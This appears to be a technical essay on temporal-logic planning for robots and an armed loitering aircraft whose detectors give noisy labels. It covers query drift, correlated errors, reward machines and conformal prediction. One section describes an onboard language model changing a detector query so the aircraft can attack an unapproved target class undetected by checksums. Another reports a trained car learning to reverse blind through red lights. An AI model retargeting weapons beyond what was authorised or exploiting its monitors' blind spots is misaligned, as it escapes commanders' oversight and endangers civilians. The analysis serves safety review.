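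Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to set ε from recordings in which the truth is known. One maximizes the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP counts correct detections, FP false alarms and FN misses. The other limits misses. It finds the largest distance among the frames in which the proposition was true for each of n calibration runs, sorts these n distances, and sets ε to the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 40 runs and α = 0.1, k is 37. If a new run is statistically like the calibration runs, there is at least a 90 percent probability that this ε catches every frame in which the proposition is true.

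In a simulated driving task, the second method raised the share of true frames that the monitor caught from 0.83 to 0.93, but the share of its detections that were correct fell from 0.87 to 0.79. The method's guarantee is against missed detections, which are the less serious error for the armed aircraft. The commander's condition concerns objects that the system wrongly counts as vehicles, and a larger ε lets in more of them.

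On recordings of real robot arms, the method reached an average F1 of 0.813, against 0.390 for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-2B. This is weak evidence against querying such models, because the comparison covered only five episodes and Qwen2-VL-2B is a small model from 2024. It also did slightly better than the method on the episode with the most steps, 0.585 to 0.531. In simulation, the method averaged 0.817, against 0.790 for the better of two other methods that use embeddings. On a task of sorting colored blocks, the method scored only 0.593.

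A reviewer could learn more about the intended target from the reference photographs than from a single word, but not what counts as close. The embedding describes the whole scene, so a photograph of a tank on a desert track may lie near an image of the same track with a truck on it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot yet fully interpret these propositions and that the method depends on how well the encoder separates the relevant concepts. Adding a photograph to Z can't raise the minimum distance, so every image that made p true still does, and others may too. A crew member who adds a picture of a bus has in effect added a target, although the proposition's name and the weights haven't changed.

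### When a language model writes the formula

In the systems described so far, people at least choose the mission's goal propositions. A language model can choose those too when it translates an order into logic. Liang, Dai and Vasile (2026), in *ViTL*, built such a system for a household robot in simulation. The user might type "Clean the chair or the couch, then turn on the tv". The language model turns this into

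F((chair ∨ couch) ∧ F tv)

where each proposition is true when the robot reaches an object of that kind. Software converts the formula into an automaton and searches it for the shortest way to finish the task. Whenever the detector finds a new object, the software searches again. A vision-language model suggests which direction to explore.

The language model, GPT-5.2, translated 95.3 percent of 2,000 commands correctly. Given a correct formula, the planner completed every task in a test that replaced actual navigation with random outcomes. When GPT-5.2 chose each next target itself, it completed 88.3 percent, sometimes visiting objects in a forbidden order or stopping too early. This is good evidence for using a formula.

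Navigation with simulated camera images was much less reliable. The robot reached a single target in 54.1 percent of 2,000 attempts, so Liang and colleagues estimate that a task with three targets in sequence would succeed about 15 percent of the time even with a perfect planner. They compared the planners in full simulation only in two scenes where navigation succeeded nearly 90 percent of the time. ViTL's paths in those scenes were 15 percent shorter on tasks that both planners completed.

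ViTL's object detector is YOLOv7, and the tests used six kinds of object: chairs, beds, potted plants, toilets, televisions and couches. The language model can arrange these in any order, but it can usefully name only objects in the detector's fixed class list. Quartey's system LIMP has no such limit. Its language model writes an LTL formula whose propositions contain free-form descriptions of objects, and the software passes these descriptions to OWL-ViT. In one instruction the user mentions "the blue one", and the language model writes "blue_sofa". Another user says they like fruit and asks the robot to put something they would like on the yellow sofa, so the language model has to decide what to fetch.

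Quartey's team tested LIMP on 150 instructions in five real environments. Depending on the type of instruction, 65 to 100 percent of its plans met all the requirements without human correction. The main source of error in locating objects was misclassification by the detector. Before planning, LIMP shows the user the object descriptions and the order of the task, and lets the user correct both. The user can also see where the detector placed each object, but the reported system did not let the user correct a wrong detection interactively.

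### New targets in an unchanged formula

Combining these parts in an armed aircraft would not take much engineering. Let "target" be true when an open-vocabulary detector finds the query q, and write the mission as

(loiter ∧ ¬engage ∧ ¬target) U (target ∧ engage)

Suppose the order is to stop the supply of an enemy artillery battery, and a language model on board sets the query q to "fuel truck". Later the aircraft receives a message that supplies now arrive in vans, and the language model changes q to "van". The aircraft can now attack a class of objects that nobody named when the mission was approved. The formula, the detector's weights and its threshold are all unchanged, so a checksum over the detector's files would still match.

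This defeats the first two premises of the argument that symbols preserve the target class. The responsible people approved the symbol "target", but the words that determine its meaning can be any text, and its function changes with the query q. LIMP's notation is better in this respect because the description is in the formula itself, so a reviewer who compared two versions would notice if "fuel truck" became "van".

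A language model can introduce errors by rewording a query, even if it keeps the same class. For example, it may replace "person" with "human" in a clause that protects bystanders, and OWL-ViT's scores show that such a substitution can affect detection. Each synonym is a different function with its own errors, so the model can't safely swap them as it could in ordinary prose.

### A tested list of queries

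The natural defense is to accept only queries on a fixed list, after engineers have tested every entry. Checking whether a query is on the list only requires comparing strings, so the check needs no learned model and a strange image cannot fool it. *From Language to Logic* (Sakano, Harrington and Xu, 2026) sketches a drone with this kind of restriction. People translate the safety rules into temporal logic by hand, and an open-vocabulary model scores each pixel only for labels that occur in the operator's rules and preferences, such as water, trees, grass and sidewalks. The design is theoretical and has no flight results.

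Such a list could be maintained like the queries in Thakur and Singhal's benchmark. Every query there has a permanent identifier and a recorded decision to accept or reject it, and rejected queries stay in the record. All comparisons use the same images, weights and thresholds. For a weapon, each approved wording would need its own tests at the permitted ranges and angles, and probably its own threshold, because results for "truck" do not carry over to "lorry".

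With frozen weights and a list of, say, 20 queries, the detector computes 20 fixed functions. In the simple design with two encoders, engineers can compute the 20 text vectors before takeoff, store them and remove the text encoder from the aircraft. The remaining network works like a closed-set detector, whose last layer also compares each region with one stored vector per class. The checksum must cover the weights and either the stored vectors or the query list. The aircraft can then no longer acquire a target class in flight, but it also loses the ability to accept new queries, which is why engineers would have chosen an open-vocabulary detector.

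The two kinds of detector still get the meaning of "vehicle" from different sources. Annotators for a closed-set detector followed instructions, which a reviewer can consult to check how they labeled wrecks. An open-vocabulary detector learned much of the meaning from image captions, whose many writers followed no common rule about wrecks. The queries on the list can be tested, but no labeling manual covers objects that the tests left out.

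The list also remains easy to extend. Adding a line to a text file takes seconds, whereas adding a class to a closed-set detector takes labeled images and a training run, which slow people down and leave records. A unit under pressure might add "van" and postpone the tests, so the restriction depends on who may edit the file and who has to sign the change.

A tested list also does not restrict what a particular mission may attack. Suppose engineers have tested "tank", "truck" and "bus", and included "bus" so that the aircraft can recognize buses and avoid them. If the language model may use any entry as the target, it can choose "bus", and the detector will find buses as reliably as the tests indicated. The commander therefore has to approve a separate list of permitted targets for each mission, and the software has to check q against that list before "target" can become true.

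## How labeling errors pass through a formula

Even an approved query and a frozen detector produce some wrong labels. The harm from a wrong label depends on the temporal operator applied to it. A formula may tolerate thousands of false positives but have its truth value permanently fixed by a single false negative, or the reverse.

### "Or" over time and "and" over time

"Eventually p" means that p holds at moment 0, or at moment 1, or at moment 2, and so on, so a single false positive is enough to make it true. "Always p" joins the same claims with "and", so a single false negative is enough to make it false. If p is negated, the errors switch roles, so a single false negative makes "eventually not p" true and a single false positive makes "always not p" false.

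The table shows the effect of a single mistake about p (or "person") during a flight. A false positive means the label is true when it should be false, and a false negative is the reverse.

| Formula | One false positive | One false negative |
|---|---|---|
| F p (eventually p) | The formula counts as satisfied though p never happened | No effect if the detector catches p at another moment |
| G ¬p (never p) | The formula counts as violated though p never happened | Hides a violation if p held only at that moment |
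| loiter U p | Ends the wait too early | Prolongs the wait, usually by one frame |
| G(engage → ¬person) | Forbids a permitted shot, if it falls at a moment of firing | Permits a forbidden shot, if it falls at a moment of firing |

The example mission is an "until" formula. One false "vehicle" label moves its automaton from "waiting" to "done", and no transition leads back, so correct labels in later frames can't undo the error. Missing a truck in one frame matters much less, because the aircraft can engage it in the next.

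### Six thousand frames of empty ground

Suppose the detector wrongly reports a vehicle in one empty frame out of 1,000. It processes ten frames a second, and the aircraft loiters for ten minutes over ground without vehicles. That makes 6,000 frames. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^6000 ≈ 0.9975

A detector that labels 99.9 percent of empty frames correctly will therefore almost certainly end the wait by mistake. Half of such flights would have a false alarm within the first 70 seconds. Reducing the chance of a false alarm to 1 percent would require a detector that errs on only one empty frame in about 600,000.

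An obvious remedy is to wait for three detections in a row. With X for "at the next moment", the pattern in LTL is vehicle ∧ X vehicle ∧ XX vehicle, and the aircraft engages at the third frame. If errors are independent across frames, the probability that three given frames are all wrong is 0.001³, or one in a billion. A run of three could begin at 5,998 places in the flight, so the rule would reduce wrong engagements from nearly every flight to about one in 167,000. It would delay engagement by a fifth of a second.

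This result depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent, which is unrealistic. Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart show nearly the same scene from nearly the same position. If a tractor's shape pushed the score above the threshold θ in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Li and colleagues identify correlated errors as a general pitfall when software queries the same model repeatedly.

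In a simple model, the average rate stays at 0.001, but each false detection has a 95 percent chance of being followed by another in the next frame. False detections then come in runs that average 20 frames, or two seconds. Ten minutes contain 0.3 such runs on average, compared with about six separate false alarms if errors were independent.

| Chance in ten minutes | Independent errors | Errors in runs |
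|---|---|---|
| At least one false detection | 99.75% | 26% |
| At least three false detections in a row | 0.0006% | 24% |

Correlation makes a false alarm less likely, because the same number of wrong frames falls into fewer episodes. But it also removes nearly all the benefit of waiting for three detections. In this model the aircraft would have to wait for 68 detections in a row, almost seven seconds, to bring the chance of a false alarm below 1 percent, and a parked tractor can stay in view much longer than that.

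Some errors are close to independent. Camera noise can push a borderline object's score above the threshold in one frame and below it in the next, and a three-frame rule is useful because it filters out most of that flicker. But cubing the error rate does not give the risk of a wrong engagement, because other mistakes persist across frames. For those, the risk depends mainly on how many misleading objects the area contains. A second look from another side, or with another kind of sensor, probably adds more evidence than the next two frames do.

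### A person missed once

We now add the rule G(engage → ¬person), which forbids firing while a person is in view. When combined with a wait, this rule is not robust against occasional misses, even though missing a person matters only at a moment of firing.

As with the limits on area and time, the condition has to be part of what ends the wait. Let "clear" be short for vehicle ∧ ¬person, so that the aircraft loiters until "clear" is true and then engages. A man is standing next to the truck, and the detector finds him in 95 percent of frames. The aircraft correctly holds its fire in all of those frames. In the first frame where the detector misses him, "clear" becomes true and the aircraft fires. If the misses are independent, the chance that this happens within ten seconds, or 100 frames, is

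1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994

If the detector has a miss rate of 5 percent per frame, the aircraft is nearly certain to act on a miss, because it checks the condition repeatedly and acts the first time it comes out true.

A runtime monitor, software that checks the formula during the flight, would not detect the error because it receives the same labels as the planner. At the moment of firing, the label contains "vehicle" and "engage" but not "person", so the monitor reports that the aircraft obeyed the rule. But if the rule is read as referring to the world rather than the labels, the aircraft violated it. Investigators would need another source, such as the recorded video, to discover the violation.

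Requiring three seconds without a reported person would almost eliminate the risk from independent misses, but it would not protect a man under an awning whom the detector misses in every frame.

### Automata that pay rewards

Much of the experimental work on wrong labels uses reward machines. These come from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Some rewards depend on the order of events. For example, a robot that earns a point for bringing coffee to an office should earn nothing if it arrives without coffee, so the reward can't be determined from its current position alone.

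A reward machine is an automaton that keeps track of such a task. At each step it takes the current label σ, a set of true propositions, and computes

next state = δ_u(current state, σ)

reward = δ_r(current state, σ)

For the example mission, the transition from "waiting" to "done" could give a reward of 1 and every other transition a reward of 0. Software can translate some variants of LTL into reward machines, so results about one often apply to the other.

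If labels may be wrong, the software no longer knows for certain which state the machine should be in. Li and colleagues compared three ways to deal with this:

- The naive method takes the most likely label and advances the machine as if that label were correct.
- Independent belief updating keeps a belief, which is a probability for each state of the machine.
- Temporal dependency modelling trains a network to estimate those probabilities directly from everything the robot has observed so far.

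Write b_t(u) for the probability of state u at time t, and m_t(σ) for the estimated probability of label σ. The second method then computes

b_{t+1}(u) = sum of b_t(u′) · m_t(σ) over all pairs (u′, σ) with δ_u(u′, σ) = u

This method makes the same mistake as the calculation for three frames in a row, because it treats repeated digs in the same cell as independent. In the simulated gold mine, one cell has an estimated 30 percent chance of containing gold, so the robot has a 30 percent chance of having gold after digging there once. The method computes 51 percent after a second dig in that cell and 1 − 0.7^k after k digs, which is 97 percent for ten digs. But the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so the correct probability stays at 30 percent.

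### Driving backwards through a red light

Li and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated tasks, including the mine. In the other three, a car had to fetch a package past a traffic light, a cleaning robot had to finish up to three chores in a kitchen, and a robot car had to touch a pillar of a named color and then enter a portal. The uncertainty in the mine came from preset probabilities. In the other tasks, it came from classifiers the team had trained on 2,000 random episodes and from things the robot could not see. The team did not set the noise to a fixed level.

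| Task | Naive | Independent belief updating | Temporal dependency modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mine | Digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | Digs in the same cells repeatedly | Digs in several different cells |
| Traffic light | Reverses through the intersection, even on red | Waits for green | Waits for green |
| Kitchen | Cleans the kitchen | Stays outside | Cleans the kitchen |
| Color matching | Learns the task | Learns the task | Learns the task |

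The car has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it reverses into the intersection. Because the light is red less than half the time, the naive method labels the crossing as "no violation". Training then rewards the car for driving where it can't see, which nobody programmed it to do. An armed aircraft trained with rounded labels might similarly learn to approach from angles at which its detector misses people.

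The kitchen robot fails for a different reason. Each chore has a one-in-three chance of being done already, and the robot can check only by entering the kitchen. Independent belief updating counts every step outside as a new chance that the chore is done. After ten steps, the computed probability is 98 percent for each chore, so the robot has no reason to enter.

Temporal dependency modelling learned about as fast as a comparison system with access to the true labels, and its final performance was about as good. A recurrent network with memory but no reward machine made little progress on any task. This supports using an explicit automaton even when its labels are unreliable. In another test, GPT-4o supplied the traffic-light labels without special training and did nearly as well as the custom classifier.

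The best method is also the most demanding, because its network needs recordings that include the machine's true state and are collected for that particular task. Li and colleagues warn that the network may perform poorly if some transitions are rare in those recordings. In the example mission, the rare transition is the engagement.

### When no reward machine fits

In those experiments the researchers supplied the reward machine. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) studies robots that have to infer the reward machine from the labels and rewards they receive. It includes an example in which wrong labels make that inference impossible.

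The robot moves in a grid of two rows and five columns. It earns 1 for carrying coffee to the office without entering a cell with an obstacle. For each cell, it estimates the probability of "coffee", "office" and "obstacle", and counts a proposition as true at 50 percent or more. On one successful route, the labels and rewards are:

| Cell | True label | Estimated label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
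| Top row, column 1 | none | none | 0 |
| Top row, column 2 | coffee | coffee, obstacle | 0 |
| Top row, column 3 | none | none | 0 |
| Top row, column 4 | none | office | 0 |
| Bottom row, column 4 | office | office | 1 |

The correct reward machine enters its failure state at the second cell because the estimated label includes an obstacle. It computes a reward of 0 for the whole route, although the robot receives 1. A different machine could ignore the false obstacle, but no machine can compensate for the false office.

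To see why, suppose the robot can also stay where it is for a step, for instance by driving into a wall. It could then follow the same route but spend the last step in the fourth cell of the top row. The estimated labels would end with "office, office", as on the successful route, but the robot would receive no reward. A reward machine computes rewards from labels alone, so it has to give both routes the same reward, no matter how many states it has.

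The people who authorize the example mission write the formula themselves, but they too cannot reword it to distinguish a decoy from a tank if both produce the same labels throughout a flight. They would need to add a proposition that is true of only one of them, and a sensor that can detect the difference.

Verginis and colleagues respond by having the robot update its estimates with each new measurement. When the estimates have changed enough, the robot discards the inferred machine and starts again. They prove that the robot eventually finds a machine equivalent to the correct one if it explores enough and if, after some finite time, its estimated labels are more likely right than wrong.

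### Learning the task from noisy labels

An alternative is to learn a reward machine that need not fit every label. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, Prob-IRM. From each recorded run with uncertain labels, it samples several versions, setting each proposition to true or false at random according to its estimated probability. A logic-based learning program then searches for a small reward machine that explains most of these versions, with a penalty for each one it leaves unexplained.

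The tests took place in a simulated office of 12 by 9 cells. In the easiest task, the robot had to fetch coffee and take it to the office. In a harder one, it had to bring the mail as well, and in the hardest, it had to visit four locations, A to D, in order. In all three, the robot had to avoid decorations. The team varied the noise by setting the probability that a reported event was real to 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5, and compared the results with those of robots that had a correct, handwritten reward machine.

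In the main tests, only the sensors for the first required event were noisy. Prob-IRM often did as well as the handwritten machine after a similar number of attempts. It did worse at 0.5 when the task included the mail, and at both 0.8 and 0.5 on the four-location task. When all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, training at 0.5 did not finish within 24 hours, and the team put the practical limit at about 0.75.

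Parać and colleagues also tested a simple threshold on the coffee task. With the probability of a reported event set at 0.8, a cut-off of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 made learning impossible because no report from a noisy sensor could pass it. Real detectors give each object a different score, so their failures would be less all-or-nothing.

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) extended the same group's method two years later, replacing the tables of action values with neural networks. It also added tasks in which a floating ball has to touch moving colored balls. The noise levels were 1.0 (no noise), 0.9 and 0.8. As before, noise affected only the first required event, or both coffee and mail in the mail task. The comparison included a learner that treats every label as correct and a recurrent network without a reward machine.

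| Task | Prob-IRM | Learner that ignores noise | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved at all levels | Good only without noise | Not solved reliably |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Solved at all levels | Good only without noise | Not solved |
| Locations A to D in order | Solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Good only without noise | Not solved |
| Red, green, blue in order | Solved at all levels | Good only without noise | Much slower |
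| Red before green, blue at any time | Solved at all levels | Worse with noise | Slower, but solved |
| Red, green, blue, cyan in order | Solved at all levels | Failed even without noise | No progress |

The researchers attribute the failure without noise in the last row to a learning program that ran out of time, so it is little evidence about the effect of labels. The other rows show that a method built for correct labels can fail when a single event becomes unreliable.

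Labeling errors do more harm in longer tasks. At a level of 0.8, robots learned to visit up to three locations in order, but did somewhat worse with four and far worse with five. If each required event has an 80 percent chance of a correct label, three events are all labeled correctly in 51 percent of runs, and five in 33 percent. Errors would accumulate in the same way in a mission with several steps, such as finding a convoy, following it and then engaging its last truck.

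When all the sensors in the coffee task were noisy, the learned machine unexpectedly did better than the handwritten one, which describes the task perfectly. At every step, the noisy labels moved a little probability into the handwritten machine's "task completed" state. Over a long attempt this probability added up, and the software could end the attempt before the robot had delivered anything. The learned machine accumulated it more slowly. This is the same effect as in the loitering calculation, and it suggests that a formula which is right for perfect labels may be a poor choice for a real detector. The formula may need confirmation steps that would be redundant if every label were correct.

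The team also replaced the artificial noise with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes, whose average F1 scores ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. The learned machine did not reach full performance with these classifiers. Neither did the handwritten machine, because its perfect description of the task could not make up for poor labels.

Both versions of the method assume that the robot receives error-free feedback on whether it completed the task, for instance from a person who checks. An aircraft that has just fired at a decoy may receive no such feedback.

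### What a belief over states can and cannot repair

Software that keeps a probability for each state of the automaton does not treat "probably not" as "no". It can also benefit from looking again. The car learned to face the traffic light, and the mining robot learned to dig in several places. An aircraft could similarly fly closer when the probability that a vehicle is present reaches 30 percent. Someone still has to choose the probability at which the aircraft may fire, so a threshold remains, but it applies to the belief instead of the detector's score.

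Such beliefs are useful only if the software accounts for correlated errors. Suppose a detector reports 90 percent of real vehicles and 10 percent of other objects, and only 1 percent of the objects in the area are vehicles. The standard Bayesian update, which Verginis and colleagues use for their cells, multiplies the odds by nine with each detection. If a decoy triggers the detector in every frame, the computed probability that it is a vehicle rises as follows:

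| Detections in a row | Computed probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 88% |
| 4 | 99% |

After less than half a second, the software is almost certain of a wrong answer. If it treated all four frames as a single observation, its estimate would stay at 8 percent. Temporal dependency modelling can learn this kind of correction, but only from recordings that contain similar decoys with correct labels.

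Some uncertainty remains however well the software tracks it. Li and colleagues prove this with a world that has two possible states that look identical. One action is rewarded in the first state, and a different action is rewarded in the second. A robot given the true labels can always choose correctly, but a robot with only its observations can do no better than guess. The aircraft also has to guess when a tank and a decoy look the same to every sensor.

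Belief tracking also assumes that the labels match what the commander meant. If the training labels counted tractors as vehicles, a belief of 99 percent that a tractor is a vehicle is correct by those labels, even if the commander meant to exclude tractors. More frames would only bring the belief closer to 100 percent. A probability of 50 percent for the burnt-out hulk could mean that the camera has a poor view of it, or that half the annotators called such wrecks vehicles. Flying closer would help only if the poor view is the cause.

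## Guarantees that take perception into account

Software that keeps a probability for the predicate "vehicle" still needs a rule for when that probability is high enough to act on. Engineers can write the rule into the formula, where reviewers can see it. They can also measure how large or frequent the detector's errors are and include that measurement in the guarantee.

### Propositions about beliefs

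The method in *Perception-Based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps* starts from a semantic map. The map lists the objects in an area and gives each one a probability distribution over positions and another over classes. The propositions are statements about this map. For the armed aircraft, one of them could be

B is true if and only if P(object i is within range) × P(object i is a vehicle) ≥ 1 − δ for at least one object i on the map

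With δ at 0.05, the product has to reach 0.95 for B to be true. If both probabilities are 0.98, the product is 0.96 and B is true, but if the second falls to 0.96, the product drops to 0.94 and B becomes false. The mission becomes (loiter ∧ ¬engage ∧ ¬B) U (B ∧ engage). B describes the map, so it is still closer to the detector reading than to the world reading.

Each proposition has its own δ because some parts of a mission matter more than others. For example, avoiding a hostile patrol may matter more than reaching a destination. δ needs to be chosen carefully where the formula contains "not". Suppose H is true when the map gives a probability of at least 0.95 that a person is near the target. The clause G(engage → ¬H) then allows the aircraft to fire when that probability is 0.90, because ¬H is true at every probability below 0.95. Whoever writes the formula therefore has to set a low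 probability threshold for a hazard, perhaps 0.01.

Checking objects one at a time also understates hazards. If two shapes near the target each independently have a 60 percent chance of being a person, the chance that at least one is a person is 84 percent.

The planner can compute in advance how much a planned flight will reduce the uncertainty about an object's position because, with a linear sensor model and known noise, that reduction depends on where the robot measures from, not on the measured values. Changes in class probabilities depend on images the robot has not yet taken, so the planner holds these probabilities constant while it plans. This means it cannot plan a detour to find out whether a shape is a truck or a tractor. It updates the probabilities during the mission and plans again when the map has changed enough.

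The method also assumes that the recognizer's output does not depend on the robot's position, as long as the object is within range. This is hard to reconcile with measurements showing that altitude, distance and viewing angle affect real detectors.

### "Unknown" as a third value

A simpler representation drops the probabilities and gives each proposition three possible values. *Seeing is Believing* (Zhao, McClinton and colleagues, 2025) uses this for a household robot that has to remove empty cups without knowing which are empty. It replaces each proposition p with two propositions, K(p) ("p is known to be true") and K(¬p) ("p is known to be false"). If both are false, p is unknown.

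This avoids treating "unknown" as "false". If smoke hides the street, the clause G(engage → K(¬civilians)) forbids a shot, because nothing has established that no civilians are there.

The planner can also respond to an unknown value by having the robot look. In Zhao and colleagues' system, an action such as looking into a cup from above is available only while it is unknown whether the cup is empty. Ordinary planning software cannot handle the action's uncertain result, so they split it into two imaginary actions, one that finds the cup empty and one that finds it full. The planner picks the outcome that suits the goal. The robot then looks, and the software replans if the result differs from the one it picked. An aircraft could similarly plan to fly around a barn, find a vehicle and engage it, but go back to loitering if it found a tractor.

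In simulation, this system did better than a vision-language model that planned directly. However, the system's planning model makes two strong assumptions: that observations are always correct, and that a fact stays known until the robot itself changes it. A street that was empty ten seconds ago may not be empty now, so an aircraft would have to let such knowledge expire. The system also never takes a second look at a convincing decoy, because the model labels it True rather than Unknown.

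### Conformal prediction with 99 scenes

To use "unknown" well, engineers need a rule for when a detector's output is too ambiguous to act on, and an error rate for that rule. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, provides both. It turns a model's scores into a set of labels that contains the correct label at a rate chosen in advance, and it requires no assumption about how good the model is. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys the method's use in robotics.

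Suppose engineers collect 99 scenes like those the aircraft will meet, each with one object. Annotators label the object "vehicle" (here meaning a military vehicle), "tractor" or "other". The detector gives each of the three labels a score, and the scores add up to 1. For each scene, the engineers compute

s = 1 − score of the annotator's label

s is small when the detector's answer is good. If the annotator wrote "tractor" and the detector gave "tractor" 0.9, s is 0.1. If the detector gave it 0.2, s is 0.8.

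The engineers accept an error rate of 10 percent, so α = 0.1. With n scenes, they take the value of s at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, counting from the smallest. Kapoor and colleagues used the same rule to limit misses. Here the position is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so they take the 90th smallest value. Suppose it is 0.62. The label set for a new object then contains every label for which 1 − score is at most 0.62, or equivalently, the score is at least 0.38. The table shows four new objects with invented scores.

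| Object | Vehicle | Tractor | Other | Label set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army truck on an open road | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | {vehicle} |
| Shape half hidden by a barn | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.07 | {vehicle, tractor} |
| Shape in thick haze | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.31 | empty |
| Good decoy of a tank | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | {vehicle} |

With a plain threshold of 0.5, the shape by the barn would have counted as a vehicle. The label set also includes "tractor", which is plausible by a standard based on the detector's record on the 99 scenes.

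If the new scene comes from the same source as the other 99, its s is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 positions in the combined ranking. In 90 of those positions, s is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration value and the set contains the correct label, so this happens with probability at least 90 percent. A worse detector has larger values of s, so its sets contain more labels, but the rate is still at least 90 percent. Lindemann and colleagues add that if ties have probability zero, the rate is at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), or 91 percent.

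A stricter target needs more scenes. The rule requires n to be at least (1 − α)/α, which is 9 scenes for an error rate of 10 percent, 99 for 1 percent and 999 for 0.1 percent. With fewer scenes, the position it specifies lies beyond the end of the list, so every set contains every label.

Label sets fit well with three-valued propositions. "Vehicle" counts as known to be true if the set is {vehicle}, and as known to be false if the set contains only other labels. If the set is empty or contains "vehicle" along with other labels, the proposition is unknown and the aircraft looks again. But the 90 percent guarantee applies to one look per scene. An aircraft that keeps looking until the set is {vehicle} gives the detector many chances to be wrong, as does a repeated check for bystanders.

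### A planner with conformalized maps

One way around this problem is to calibrate on whole missions. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for a ground robot that has to reach a known place while staying at least 4 meters from people, 2 meters from trucks, 1 meter from cars and half a meter from trees. The robot does not know in advance where these objects are, so it divides the ground into cells and updates the probability of each label for each cell as it drives.

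To calibrate, the team used 50 simulated environments in which the true labels were known. For each environment, they recorded only the largest error, measured as 1 − p(true label), over all observed cells, all moments and a sample of routes. These 50 values determine the cut-off for the label sets. Because each environment counts as a single observation, errors in successive frames don't need to be independent. How long a mistake lasts doesn't matter either, since only the largest error is recorded.

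If a cell's label set contains several labels, the planner uses the one that requires the greatest distance. In one test, a person stood partly hidden behind trees. The most likely label for the person's cell was "tree", but the label set also contained "person", so the robot stayed 4 meters away. If this rule leaves no route to the goal, the robot explores until some of the label sets shrink.

The team compared this planner with two others in 61 new environments. The first treated the map's probabilities as accurate and added labels until their probabilities summed to the target. The second used only the most likely label.

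| Planner | Target | All label sets correct | Missions completed | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal label sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |
| Conformal label sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Conformal label sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Map probabilities taken as accurate | 95% | 58.3% | 93.3% | 69.7 m |
| Map probabilities taken as accurate | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
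| Map probabilities taken as accurate | 85% | 35.0% | 75.0% | 62.5 m |
| Most likely label only | none | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |

The third column is a strict measure, since a single wrong cell at any moment counts as a failure. Many wrong cells are far from the route, which probably explains why missions succeeded more often than maps were entirely correct. The result of 93.4 percent is slightly below its target of 95 percent. Sundarsingh and colleagues attribute this to the limited numbers of environments and routes, which is plausible with only 61 tests.

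These results also matter for propositions about beliefs. When the planner treated the map's probabilities as accurate, with a 95 percent target, all its label sets were correct in only 58 percent of environments. A formula that requires a probability of 0.95 therefore gives a much weaker guarantee than that number suggests, unless someone has checked the probabilities against real outcomes.

The guarantee accounts for wrong labels but not missing measurements. It assumes that the sensor has a view in every direction and detects every object within range, although the simulated robot's camera covered only 90 degrees. The team saw no failures from this limited view. If a sensor gets no return from an object, the map shows free space there, and the label sets can't correct the error. The objects also stood still, and the robot had its goal's location in advance. An aircraft searching for moving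 targets would have neither advantage, so it would need a guarantee that is harder to provide.

### What the 90 percent averages over

Coverage is the rate at which label sets contain the correct label, but a commander wants to know how often the aircraft is right when it fires. In the earlier area with 10 targets among 1,000 objects, suppose the aircraft fires whenever the label set is exactly {vehicle}. The set is {vehicle} for 9 of the 10 target vehicles and for 30 tractors. It misses the correct label for the tenth vehicle and contains the correct label for the remaining 960 objects. Coverage is 969 out of 1,000, or 96.9 percent, which is above the coverage target, but 30 of the 39 objects the aircraft fires at are tractors.

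Average coverage can also hide poor coverage in some conditions. If 80 percent of the calibration scenes are in daylight and the rest are at dusk, coverage of 97 percent in daylight and 62 percent at dusk averages 90 percent, but a unit that flies only at dusk gets 62 percent coverage.

Even for the same mix of scenes, the coverage rate varies with the calibration set. Lindemann and colleagues explain that it follows a beta distribution. With 99 scenes and α = 0.1, its mean is 90 percent and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so about 19 calibration sets in 20 give a rate between 83 and 95 percent. Engineers can have more certainty if they accept larger label sets. To be 90 percent confident that their calibration set gives at least 90 percent coverage, they would take the 94th smallest value instead of the 90th. Sundarsingh and colleagues used this kind of correction for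 their planner.

"Correct" means the label set contains the annotator's label, so the rate depends on how the annotators labeled hulks and tractors. If they worked from photographs and mistook decoys for tanks, each decoy the detector also mistakes for a tank counts as a success. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on a test range, where the staff know which objects are decoys, but they then have to guess which decoys an enemy will use.

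### Coverage for each class

Engineers can address the problem in the tractor example by calibrating each class separately, which gives class-wise coverage. They compute one cut-off from the scenes with vehicles, another from those with tractors and a third from the rest. A label enters the set if it meets its own cut-off. At α = 0.1, on average at least 90 percent of tractors get a set that contains "tractor", so at most 10 percent can get the set {vehicle}. This bound holds however rare vehicles are in the area.

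This is a great improvement for the armed aircraft, because it limits the error the commander cares about most. But a 10 percent error rate on 990 objects still allows 99 mistakes. Bringing the expected number below one would require an α of about 0.001 for every class other than "vehicle", and at least 999 calibration scenes for each of those classes.

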